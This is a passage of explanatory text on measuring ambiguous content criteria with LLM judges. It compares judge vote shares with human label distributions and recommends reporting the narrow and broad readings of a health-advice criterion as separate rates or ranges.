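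But a judge's votes are a poor substitute for the distribution of human opinion. If 20% of its paths use the narrow reading, the share of doctors or users who would do so may differ, because the judge's share depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. A company that wants to know how people would divide can ask the model to predict the split. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four datasets with several human labels per item. On all four, the average of ten predictions per item was closer to the human distribution than a single prediction was. On the irony dataset, though, a single prediction was no better than assuming the same average split for every item, and the average of ten was only slightly better. The predictions therefore need checking against human labels before anyone relies on them.

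For most purposes, it is better to treat each reading as a separate criterion and report both rates. For example, the company could report that 3% of replies contain personal recommendations and 15% contain health information of any kind. This shows how much the two readings differ, and the company can still compare each figure from month to month. It requires at least two calls per reply, but each criterion needs less voting if the rewritten criteria produce fewer split votes. If a reading cannot be defined precisely, the company can give a range by counting the disputed replies first as all "no" and then as all "yes". Nakamura and colleagues develop statistical bounds of this kind, using disagreement between models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous.

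Some uses still need a single label. If the company blocks replies before users see them, it might use the broad reading and block the headache reply. If it is checking compliance with a ban on personal recommendations, it should use the narrow reading, which allows the reply.
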